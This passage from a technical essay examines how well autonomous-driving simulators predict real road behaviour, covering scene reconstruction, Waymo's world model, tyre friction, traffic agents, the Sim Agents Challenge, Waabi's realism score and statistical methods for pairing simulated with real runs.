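Part of the reason is that a car driving along a street photographs it from positions almost on one line, and many different arrangements of objects would produce nearly the same photographs. Suppose a pole stands 22 metres straight ahead and the reconstruction has put it at 20. The two positions look almost the same from the recorded line. The simulated pole's direction is wrong by 0.13 degrees when viewed from half a metre to the side, and by 0.77 degrees from three metres, which is equivalent to moving the real pole sideways by 30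 centimetres. Lidar reduces this problem because it measures distances directly, and UniSim uses it to locate surfaces.

The recording also lacks whatever the original car could not see, such as the pavement behind a parked van. According to *ExtraGS* (2025), the road surface is hard to reconstruct because cameras view it at a shallow angle and it has little texture. Moving other vehicles causes similar damage. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) describes holes where a vehicle used to stand, and recorded light and shadows that no longer fit the scene. Vehicles that leave their recorded paths also expose sides that no camera captured, and according to *RECAST* (2026), the resulting artefacts can interfere with the planner's visual input. The software might brake for a smudge in the lane or fail to detect a blurred motorcycle.

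Some developers repair such images with a generative model, which replaces blurs and holes with plausible detail. In *WildCity* (2026), every reconstruction method degraded outside the recorded path, and a repair model removed some of the artefacts while "hallucinating coherent structures in unobserved regions". If the model draws a hedge where the real street has a driveway, the simulation will never include a car reversing out of that driveway. Repair also improves the look of an image more readily than its content. At a three-metre shift, *SymDrive* (2025) reduced the Fréchet distance to 74.82, from 130.75 for a standard splatting method. A measure of how well the vehicles in the image overlap with their intended positions rose only from 0.498 to 0.582, where 1 would be exact.

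These views are hard to check because, as *GA-Drive* (2026) notes, a vehicle cannot drive along several paths at once. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) replaced the recorded path with a lane change. It had no real image for comparison, so it checked whether vehicles appeared where the simulator had placed them. That test would not reveal a missing kerb. Driving the street again in the other lane gives a better reference, although the light and the parked cars will have changed.

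Reconstruction is therefore most accurate when the new software drives much as the recorded car did, but then the engineer learns little beyond what the recording already showed. It is less accurate when the software swerves or changes lanes, which is often the decision being tested. In some tests, every image comes from a viewpoint that the original camera never had. Urtasun (2023), in *Introducing UniSim, one of the core groundbreaking technologies powering Waabi World*, says that Waabi can use a car's recording to simulate a truck by raising the sensors to new positions.

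### World models and events nobody recorded

A world model learns from recorded video, and sometimes lidar, and does not need an explicit 3D scene. If the driving software brakes, the model generates images in which the car ahead approaches more slowly, and the software responds to those images. This process does not require calculating tyre forces or lines of sight. The accuracy of the images depends on how well the model has learned the way such scenes normally develop.

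Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further so that it also generates lidar data in the form that Waymo's sensors produce. Engineers can control a simulation by specifying the vehicle's actions, by arranging the roads, signals and other road users, or by writing instructions that change the weather or time of day. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received.

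Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splats break down. It also claims the model can simulate situations its fleet never directly observed, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. It illustrates these claims with sample videos but publishes no error measurements with them. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, but says a more efficient version of the model can handle them.

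Videos can teach a model what an elephant looks like and how it walks, but if no Waymo car has ever scanned one, the model has to infer the lidar returns from what it learned about other objects. It must also simulate how the elephant reacts to an approaching car, and there is probably little footage of that. *ReinDriveGen* reports that generative driving simulators have trouble with drifting or spinning vehicles because their training data rarely contain any. Genie 3's broader training may help, but the sample videos cannot show how much.

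In February 2026, Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quoted two critics. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving safety, said, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She said that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that developers are not doing enough of it.

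Waymo replied that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and thirteen times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This record is evidence that Waymo's whole development process, including simulation, produces safe cars in the conditions those miles covered. It doesn't settle Koopman's question, because it can't reflect events the fleet has never encountered. Waymo also told Axios that its internal benchmarks showed the highest realism to date, but outsiders can't check them.

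Waymo could test the model more directly on rare events that the fleet did record. It could withhold those recordings from training, have the model generate the same events and compare the results. A close match would raise confidence in the model's simulation of similar events more than in its simulation of elephants. If the driving software failed to handle a virtual elephant, the failure would still be worth investigating, but a pass would add little to a safety claim.

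### Brakes, tyres and steering

To simulate braking, a vehicle model converts brake pressure into a turning force on each wheel. The force each tyre can pass to the road is at most the friction coefficient μ times the load on the wheel. The simulator divides the total force by the vehicle's mass to get the deceleration, updates the speed and position, and repeats the calculation for the next time step. The result can be wrong if the model ignores worn tyres, hot brakes, a heavy load or a slope.

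When a car brakes on a level road as hard as its tyres allow, the mass cancels out, which leaves the stopping distance used earlier, v² / (2μg). With gravity g at 9.81 metres per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second needs 25.5 metres at a friction of 0.8 and 29.1 metres at 0.7. Both values are plausible for a dry road, so this is a subtler error than confusing wet with dry. Suppose the simulator uses 0.8, the road provides 0.7, and an obstacle is 27 metres ahead when the brakes take hold. The simulated car stops 1.5 metres short, and the real one hits the obstacle at

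√(20² − 2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 27) ≈ 5.4 metres per second,

or 19 kilometres per hour. Because the distance depends on the square of the speed, the same friction error costs 3.6 metres at 20 metres per second but 8.2 metres at 30.

In gentler driving the error may have no effect. A friction of 0.7 allows a deceleration of up to 6.9 metres per second squared, so a car that brakes at 3 for a red light stops in the same place under either value. Even if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the software can detect that the gap is closing too fast and brake harder, until the tyres reach their limit. A developer could therefore run thousands of ordinary simulated drives that closely match real ones and still have the wrong friction for an emergency stop.

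The same kind of feedback can mask steering errors. In *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*, García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) ran a steering controller in CARLA and in a real Citroën C4. CARLA had no model of that car, so they simulated a similar one, a Toyota Prius. At low speed, a car's turning radius is roughly its wheelbase divided by the tangent of the steering angle, so a car with a 4% longer wheelbase has a 4% larger turning radius at the same angle. A controller that keeps measuring its distance from the planned path will turn the wheel slightly further to compensate, and the two cars may follow nearly identical paths. The researchers compared the control actions as well as the sideways error, which made them more likely to find such a difference.

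### Other road users

Replayed traffic cannot react to the test vehicle. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) uses the term pose divergence for the difference between the vehicle's recorded and simulated positions. As that difference grows, replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones.

Rule-based drivers do react. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

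a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where a is its maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would like to drive, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it wants to keep. (The exponent 4 is a common choice.) Take a car at 10 metres per second that would like to drive at 15 and has exactly the 20-metre gap it wants. With a at 1.5 metres per second squared, it slows very gently, at 0.3. If the test vehicle cuts in and halves the gap, it immediately brakes at 4.8 (holding s* fixed for simplicity). The model never looks at a phone or closes the gap to keep someone out. Montali and colleagues call such agents overly accommodating, and software that forces its way into a lane may look safer among them than it is.

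Learned agents are meant to fall between these extremes. One widely used example, SMART, works much like a language model. Its developers divided recorded driving into a vocabulary of half-second movements and trained a network to predict each road user's next movement from the map and the recent past. The simulator carries out the predicted movements, and the new scene becomes the input for the next prediction.

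A planner's test score can change considerably depending on which program drives the other vehicles. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran several planners through the same 1,000 crowded scenarios and changed only that program. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise receives up to 100 points for comfort and lane keeping. In the table, the self-play planner learned by driving among copies of itself, the imitation planner is SMART, and the rule-based planner won a 2023 planning competition.

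| Other vehicles | Self-play planner | Imitation planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 38.8 | 37.7 | 20.6 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| SMART | 48.5 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Self-play agents | 59.5 | 33.3 | 29.1 |

The self-play planner leads the imitation planner by 19 points in Intelligent Driver Model traffic but by only one under log replay. The imitation planner gets its best score under log replay, probably because it tends to drive like the original car, and the recorded traffic fits that car's movements. The traffic model therefore matters, but none of the rows shows how the planners would do in real traffic, so a developer needs other evidence to decide which row to believe.

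### What the Sim Agents Challenge measures

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, compares traffic models with recorded traffic. Entrants receive a map and about a second of recorded movement, and must generate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The challenge represents vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as moving boxes, so it does not test simulated images or lidar. Agents must update ten times a second in response to the changing scene. The rules require the model of the test vehicle to be separable from the model of the other road users, so that a developer could in principle substitute new driving software.

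Only one future actually happened, so the score measures how probable the 32 simulated futures make it. For each road user and moment, the program sorts a simulated quantity, such as speed, into bins and finds the share of simulations in the bin that contains the real value. If 8 of the 32 simulations fall into the right bin at one moment and 16 at the next, the shares are 0.25 and 0.5. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which takes the geometric mean of these shares, here √(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35, and then adds up the results for the different quantities with fixed weights. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, these quantities cover motion (speed, acceleration and turning), interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision) and the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and running red lights).

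A simple collision count is not enough because, as Montali and colleagues point out, agents could get a perfect score by standing still. Waymo added the red-light measure in 2025 and changed how it calculates time to collision. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the metrics change every year, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. For example, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version.

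According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) compares results on the 2025 version of the contest. Agents that continue at constant velocity score 0.3985, and the two best models, SMART-R1 and TrajTok, score 0.7855 and 0.7852. The recorded real traffic scores 0.8330, so by this measure the best models close about 89% of the gap between constant velocity and real traffic.

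That percentage exaggerates how close the models are to being reliable test partners. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than self-play agents that scored 0.725. The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one scenario from *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), measurement noise makes a recorded car appear to hit the road boundary, and agents that avoided the boundary scored lower than agents that sometimes hit it. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of scenarios. The challenge also scores only selected agents, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second evaluation that checks every moving vehicle for collisions and traffic violations.

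Another limit, more important for premise 3, is that the challenge compares agents with what happened around the car that made the recording. Entrants have to imitate that car as well. A developer testing new software needs to know how other drivers would respond to actions that the original car did not take. The rule about separable models allows that test, but the leaderboard does not score it.

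### How small errors grow

Section 2 considered a single difference between two drives, which each cycle multiplied by a constant factor. An imperfect simulator adds a new error in every cycle as well. If each cycle multiplies the existing error by k and adds a further amount c, the error after n cycles is

c (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1).

Suppose the simulator adds an error c of one centimetre in each of n = 50 cycles, which together last five seconds, and the existing error is multiplied by k each cycle. If k is 0.9, the total error levels off at about 10 centimetres, because the software's corrections then remove as much as the simulator adds. If k is 1, the error reaches 50 centimetres. If k is 1.1, it reaches 11.6 metres, about ten times what a single one-centimetre error at the start would grow to.

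Learned agents can also increase k as they drift. They learned from recordings in which people mostly stayed in their lanes, so an agent that has wandered towards the kerb has few examples to draw on. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes it further from familiar scenes. Lu and colleagues observed this drift in their own model. By the end of eight seconds, its road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as those in the recordings.

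One remedy is to train the agents in a closed loop, so that they learn to recover from their own mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues do this by using the challenge's realism score as a reward, so that training reinforces driving that raises the score. This improves realism by that measure, but it also makes the score weaker as independent evidence, because a model trained on a score can also learn to raise it without driving more realistically.

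Errors in different parts of the simulator can also add up within one manoeuvre. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 20 metres per second behind a car that is coming to a halt, and stops four metres short of it. In reality, the software would have detected the hazard two metres later, the car ahead would have stopped two metres sooner, and the friction would have been 0.75 instead of 0.8, which adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance. The four-metre margin covers any two of these errors, but all three come to 5.7 metres, and the real car hits the one ahead at 5 metres per second. A team that validates each part separately against a tolerance of two metres would approve all three.

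### One model behind driver, simulator and critic

The stages of a simulator can also share a source of error with the software they test. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described three systems built on a single foundation model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates the virtual world, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" model for each task, then trains a smaller "student" model to imitate each teacher. The Driver's student runs in the car, while the Simulator's and Critic's students make it practical to run and assess tests on a very large scale.

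The three systems also train one another. The Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties. In a second loop, the Critic searches real drives for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train the Driver on. The Simulator then tests the improved Driver, the Critic verifies the correction, and Waymo releases the software once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

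The Driver, Simulator and Critic could share blind spots that come from their foundation model. This is an inference from the design, since Waymo doesn't discuss the possibility and Koopman's remark about AI talking to AI concerns synthetic data in general. If the foundation model handled loads that stick out behind a truck poorly, the Driver might treat the truck's tailgate as its rear end, and the Simulator might draw the load too short or leave it out. The Critic would then detect an ordinary gap and nothing to flag. If each system independently missed 5% of hazards, all three would miss the same one in about 1 case in 8,000. If the foundation model caused every miss, they would all miss it in 1 case in 20. The true figure is unknown and probably lies between these extremes, but duplicate systems give little protection against a fault they share, as happened with the duplicate computers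 on Ariane 5.

The design also includes some protection. Waymo trains each teacher for a different task, which may correct some inherited weaknesses. A separate onboard layer checks the Driver's planned path, but this may not help if the car has not detected the load. Real driving is the strongest safeguard. A real load reflects laser light whether or not the foundation model recognises it, and a collision leaves damage that people will report even if the Critic misses it. Near misses are more likely to go unnoticed, because Waymo relies on the Critic to find them automatically.

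A shared foundation also has an advantage, because a better understanding of protruding loads would improve the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic at once. To find out whether all three miss the same things, Waymo could run an unrelated developer's detector on the simulated scenes, or have people review a random sample of the drives that the Critic passed. If the reviewers found mistakes that both the Driver and the Critic had missed, Waymo could check whether the Simulator reproduces the hazards involved.

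## How agreement between simulation and road is measured

No simulator reproduces the road exactly, so a developer has to measure whether the differences change the outcome of a test. Visual realism is how closely simulated images resemble real ones to a human viewer. Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces a chosen property, such as braking distance. Predictive validity is how well a simulated result predicts the real result of the same test. A simulator can have any one of these without the other two.

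Suppose a real car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a stalled van 60 metres ahead and immediately brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after 40 metres, 20 metres short of the van. The table compares this stop with the results from three simulators that run the same software.

| | Images | Distance at detection | Braking (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | live | 60 m | 5 | stops 20 m short |
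| Visual realism only | like video | 75 m | 8 | stops 50 m short |
| Braking fidelity only | like a cartoon | 35 m | 5 | hits the van at 7 m/s |
| Predictive validity only | like a cartoon | 50 m | 6.7 | stops 20 m short |

The simulator with lifelike images leaves out sensor noise and gives the tyres too much grip. The one with accurate brakes raises a false alarm because its detector, trained on photographs, recognises the cartoon van too late. The simulator in the last row gets the right answer because its two errors cancel. Late detection leaves the car 10 metres less room to stop, but the overly strong brakes shorten its stopping distance by 10 metres. The errors cancel only at this speed. At 25 metres per second, the real car needs 62.5 metres to stop and hits the van at 5 metres per second, while the simulated car needs 47 metres and stops 3 metres short of the van. A good prediction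 in one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence about another, unless the developer also has reason to trust the simulator's individual parts.

Not everyone uses these words in the same way. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, says that realism means the software drives in the simulator as it would in the same situation on the road, and has nothing to do with visual appearance. This meaning is much closer to predictive validity.

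Researchers usually measure only part of the agreement between simulation and road. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) use metrics from more than one of four categories: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

### Comparing sensor data

An engineer can rebuild a recorded street in the simulator, render it from the original camera's position, and average the difference in brightness between matching pixels. This average weights every pixel equally. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall fills 0.06% of a 1920 × 1080 image, so leaving her out of the simulation would hardly change the average, and would change it far less than making the sky slightly brighter.

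Running an object detector on both real and simulated images, as Yang and colleagues did with UniSim, emphasises what the driving software needs. For *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (2020), Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues built a scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a series-production detector on the real and simulated video and compared its performance. With this method, an engineer might learn that a simulator is good enough for daylight but not for fog.

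A detection score does not reflect the order in which errors occur. Suppose a detector that runs ten times a second misses a pedestrian in 10 out of 100 frames, in both real and simulated video. The score is the same however those misses are distributed. If they are scattered, the tracking software will usually fill the gaps. If all ten come in a row just as the pedestrian steps into view, detection is delayed by a second, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres further before braking.

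The comparison is also open-loop, so it can't show how an early error affects later images. Only experiments can show whether a better image score goes with more accurate driving, and the answer may depend on the task. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests this connection separately for vehicle detection and lane keeping.

### Comparing distributions of behaviour

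A developer can compare statistics over many drives, such as how fast vehicles travel or how often they brake hard, instead of matching individual scenes. This needs no paired tests, so any large set of recordings can be used. *REARL* (2026) compares simulated with recorded highway traffic by the distribution of speeds, the average spacing, the time headway (the time a car takes to cover the gap to the one ahead) and the rate of lane changes. When the simulated figures diverge from the recorded ones during a simulation, a large language model helps adjust the simulated drivers. The paper leaves collision rates and rare dangerous events to future work, although a safety claim depends heavily on both.

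Urtasun objects that two sets of drives can have the same statistics for different reasons. In her example, the software brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road because it falsely detects shredded tyres on a highway. If each happened 20 times in 1,000 drives, the rates of hard braking would match, but an engineer who used the simulator to find the cause would repair the wrong fault.

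Her objection applies to claims about particular failures. Comparing distributions is still useful as a first check because a mismatch reveals a problem. If real drivers change lanes twice as often as simulated ones on the same kind of road, the traffic model needs work.

### Comparing trajectories

A paired test runs the same software release through the same situation on the road and in simulation. This produces two trajectories, each a list of positions and times, and the engineer has to reduce the difference between them to a number.

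One common measure is the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses it because it accounts for both the position and the order of the points. However, it does not measure timing. If the simulated car follows exactly the same line as the real one but a second behind, the Fréchet distance is zero. At 20 metres per second, that delay puts the cars 20 metres apart and could determine whether a crossing pedestrian is still in the road when the car arrives.

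Correlation misses a constant difference between two signals because it measures only whether they rise and fall together. If a simulated car always drives 2 metres per second faster than the real one, their speeds still have a perfect correlation of 1. In the Volvo Cars study, Fei and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative error, which divides the typical difference between the two signals by the typical size of the real one. They call an error below 10% excellent and one above 30% poor.

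In one of their runs, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. The test car's speed had a correlation of 0.99 and an error of 9%, but its distance to the stationary vehicle had an error of 44%. Small speed differences add up to larger position differences: a car that is 1 metre per second too fast for five seconds ends up 5 metres further on, which matters a great deal when the remaining gap is short. (Two runs of this scenario went poorly on the track, so the simulator may not account for the whole error.)

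The choice of measure can reverse a scenario's ranking. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with tests that mixed real and virtual traffic, using five metrics in five ordinary scenarios. All the correlations were between 0.985 and 0.993. The junction without traffic lights was the worst of the five scenarios by average error, but the best by a measure of how well the patterns of movement match over time.

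They also aligned the trajectories before comparing them, using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis until two curves match as closely as possible. This compensates for differences in pace between real drives, but it also removes part of any delay that the test platform introduced. Cui and colleagues name such delays as one cause of the extra oscillation in their mixed tests.

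No single number covers all of this, so some studies report several. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports the Fréchet distance, failure rates and the share of the drive spent outside a permitted corridor. Engineers can also keep part of the loop the same in both settings to find out where a difference starts. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers gave a racing car's controller the same target path in simulation as on the track. Any remaining difference had to come from the control software's response or the simulated vehicle, because the planner could not choose a different line.

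### Waabi's 99.7%

In March 2025, Urtasun announced that Waabi World, her company's simulator, had scored 99.7% for realism in paired tests, and called on other developers to publish their figures. According to Axios, Waabi was still citing the score in February 2026, and other companies did not share similar measurements.

Waabi starts from a recording of a real truck and builds a digital twin, a reconstruction of the road, the weather, the light and the other road users. The twin supplies the opening moments of the simulation. From then on, the software release that drove the real truck drives the virtual one in a closed loop, typically for tens of seconds. Waabi then compares the two trajectories and calculates

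realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

This test is demanding because an error in the simulated sensor data, traffic, computer delays or gear shifts can push the virtual truck off the real one's course. It also answers Urtasun's objection to comparing distributions, since each simulated drive must match its own real counterpart.

The announcement doesn't define the relative distance or give the number of paired tests. Transport Topics reports that Waabi divides its recordings into snippets of about 20 seconds and runs many thousands of them. Urtasun explained the score using the example of a truck travelling at 30 metres per second. She said that by the time the truck has advanced 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Ten centimetres is 0.33% of 30 metres, which fits a score of 99.7% if the relative distance is the error divided by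 the distance travelled.

If that reading is correct, the same score allows a larger error on a longer path. An error of 0.3% is 9 centimetres over 30 metres, 1.2 metres over 400 metres, and 1.8 metres over the 600 metres that a truck covers in 20 seconds at highway speed. At that speed, a truck 1.2 metres too far along its lane is only 0.04 seconds early, but a truck 1.2 metres too far to the left is partly in the next lane, because a truck 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has about half a metre to spare on each side. A score that combines both directions does not distinguish between these errors.

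Averaging can also hide a few very bad matches. If 990 out of 1,000 simulated drives matched perfectly and the other ten had a relative distance of 30%, the score would still be 99.7%. An error that large could arise if the truck braked hard only in simulation or only on the road, and a safety claim depends on such cases.

Waabi published individual scores for five manoeuvres: giving room to a vehicle on the shoulder, taking an exit, letting others merge, passing a slow truck and changing lanes for merging traffic. The scores range from 99.0% to 99.8% and average 99.4%. If the headline figure is a simple average over all the tests, the other tests must have scored slightly higher on average, perhaps because many of them consist of steady highway driving. The lowest scores, or the average of the worst 1%, would be more informative than a more precise overall average.

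None of the five manoeuvres is a near-collision. Transport Topics mentions hard braking and oncoming traffic among the situations tested, but gives no separate scores for them. Ordinary manoeuvres provide some evidence about emergencies, because an emergency begins with the same sensors, delays and steering, but very little about tyre friction at its limit or about close decisions between two manoeuvres.

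Recordings of normal operation are unlikely to fill this gap. If Waabi ran 10,000 snippets of 600 metres each, they would cover 6,000 kilometres, or about 3,700 miles. Urtasun estimates that human drivers have roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles. Near misses are more common, but a random sample of this size could still contain very few.

When the virtual truck drives as the real one did, it stays near the recorded path, where the reconstruction is most accurate. A new software release might swerve where the old one braked, and the old release's score would be little evidence of how accurate the simulated views are from the new path. Waabi could test this on a closed track by building the twin from one drive and then driving the real truck past the same soft targets along a different path. It could also perform emergency stops on the track and pair them with simulated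 ones.

Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival developer Wayve, called a 99.7% match in trajectory a strong result, but said its significance was unclear without technical details. That seems fair. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching trajectories across very many situations "that reflect reality" would basically prove that simulation and the real world do not differ. The published figures do not show whether the situations Waabi selected meet that condition.

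### Comparing verdicts

To support a safety claim, a developer needs to know whether the vehicle fails the same tests in simulation and in reality. A smaller difference in images or movement doesn't by itself establish this, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and in reality, and the vehicle fails 20 of them in reality. The simulator reproduces 10 of those failures and predicts 10 others that don't happen in reality.

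| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The verdicts agree in 980 scenarios, or 98%, but the simulator misses half of the real failures, and half of the failures it reports are false alarms. A program that passed every scenario without simulating anything would also reach 98% agreement, because 980 of the scenarios are real passes. Comparing overall failure rates would not reveal these errors either, because the rate is 2% both in simulation and on the road.

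The value of a simulated pass is also easy to overestimate. A scenario picked at random has a 2% chance of failing on the road. After a simulated pass, the chance is still about 1% (10 in 980), or half as high. Overall agreement is less useful to report than the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of simulated failures that also occur on the road, which are both 50% here.

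These shares are uncertain when there are few failures. If the simulator reproduces 10 of 20 real failures, a 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from 27% to 73%, even with the 1,000 paired tests. Another thousand easy scenarios would barely narrow the interval because they would add few failures. The developer needs more real failures, and can get them safely only by using soft targets or virtual road users on a closed track.

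Verdicts also omit the margin by which a car passes or fails. If the simulated car stops five centimetres short of a barrier and the real one just touches it, the verdicts disagree although the simulator was nearly right. The verdicts agree if both cars crash, even if one hits at 2 metres per second and the other at 15. An engineer can recognise both cases by reading the trajectories alongside the verdicts.

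### Ranking software releases, and what NAVSIM's correlations compare

Developers who only want to compare software releases need a simulator that ranks the releases correctly, even if its scores are wrong. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a robotics paper, measures this by testing several versions of a system in simulation and in reality, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of results. A value near 1 means versions that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality. If the value is near 0, developers can't use the simulator to choose between versions.

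The correlation becomes unstable when the versions have similar real success rates, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), another robotics paper. A rank correlation addresses the question more directly because it compares only the order of the versions. The mean maximum rank violation also accounts for the size of a mistake. Putting two versions with real success rates of 90% and 91% in the wrong order therefore counts much less than doing so with two versions at 60% and 90%.

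Both methods require real results on one side of the comparison. The correlations reported for NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, do not have them. NAVSIM gives the software real sensor data from a single moment (with up to 1.5 seconds of history) and asks for a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The software gets no new sensor data and can't change its plan. For each scene, the score is

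C × R × (5T + 5P + 2S) / 12,

where C stands for avoiding collisions, R for staying on the road, T for keeping a safe time to collision, P for progress and S for comfort. Each normally ranges from 0 to 1. A car that does everything right but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, and one that causes a collision with another road user scores 0.

*NAVSIM* (2024) tested whether this quick calculation agrees with longer, closed-loop driving. Its developers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through 396 scenarios and compared the NAVSIM score with the closed-loop score from nuPlan, an established simulator. The NAVSIM score correlated better with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's own open-loop score did, both in rank and in value. The comparison involved no real car, and it did not cover perception because nuPlan gave the planners the exact positions of other road users.

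The two scores are also similar because NAVSIM's formula is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score, and both used recorded traffic that did not react in the main comparison. If the formula gives too much weight to progress, both scores will be too high for the same overconfident planner. The result supports using NAVSIM as a faster substitute for nuPlan, which is what its developers set out to show. They caution that a high NAVSIM score doesn't always imply a high closed-loop score, since errors can accumulate in a longer drive.

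A later study, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), compares NAVSIM with the Bench2Drive benchmark. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), Bench2Drive is based on CARLA, so this is again a comparison with a simulator rather than with the road.

### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Paired runs can also improve an estimate of real performance, even if the simulator is biased. Suppose a developer wants to know how close the car comes to other vehicles on average. It has n scenarios with both a real and a simulated result, and k more with only a simulated result. Statisticians call the following method control variates:

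estimate = F − β (G − G′).

In the paired scenarios, F is the average real result and G is the average simulated result. G′ is the average simulated result in the additional scenarios, and β sets the strength of the correction.

For example, in 100 paired scenarios the real car might keep an average distance of 10.0 metres and the simulated car 9.0 metres. In 10,000 extra simulated scenarios, the average is 9.4 metres. With β at 1, the estimate is 10.0 − (9.0 − 9.4) = 10.4 metres. The extra simulations show that the 100 paired scenarios happened to be slightly tighter than usual, so the method raises the real average by 0.4 metres. The simulator's one-metre error cancels because it affects G and G′ equally.

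The error doesn't have to be constant. As long as the paired and additional scenarios come from the same mix of situations, G and G′ have the same expected value, so their difference does not bias the estimate (estimating β from the same pairs adds only a very small bias). A poor simulator gives a smaller benefit because its results correlate less with the real ones. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

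Var(F₁) / n × [1 − ρ² k / (n + k)],

where Var(F₁) is the variance of a single real result and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The part in front of the brackets is the variance without any simulation. When simulated runs are plentiful, the factor in brackets approaches 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19, so 19 real runs are as informative as 100 would be without the simulator. At 0.5 it is 0.75, and the developer saves only a quarter of the real runs.

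The same calculation applies to the verdict table. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the correlation between the real and simulated verdicts is 0.49, which gives a factor of 0.76. The developer would therefore need about 24% fewer real tests to estimate the failure rate with this simulator, which agreed with reality 98% of the time.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on real driving at NVIDIA. They ran the same driving software in real vehicles and in an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had 138 paired runs and 781 simulated runs for intersections, and 75 paired runs and 423 simulated runs for curved roads. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. For both measures, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9.

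Using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimated closest distance by 82.9% at intersections and 69.5% on curved roads. It reduced the variance of the estimated distance from the lane centre at intersections by 81.7%. A fourth reduction, reported as 74.3%, does not match the variances printed beside it. At intersections, the standard error of the closest distance fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 metres. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would have taken 807 real runs instead of 138.

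The correlation in that case was 0.995, so the number of simulated runs limited the benefit. With 781 simulated runs for 138 pairs, even a perfect correlation could reduce the variance by at most 85%. With unlimited simulated runs, a correlation of 0.995 would reduce it by 99%.

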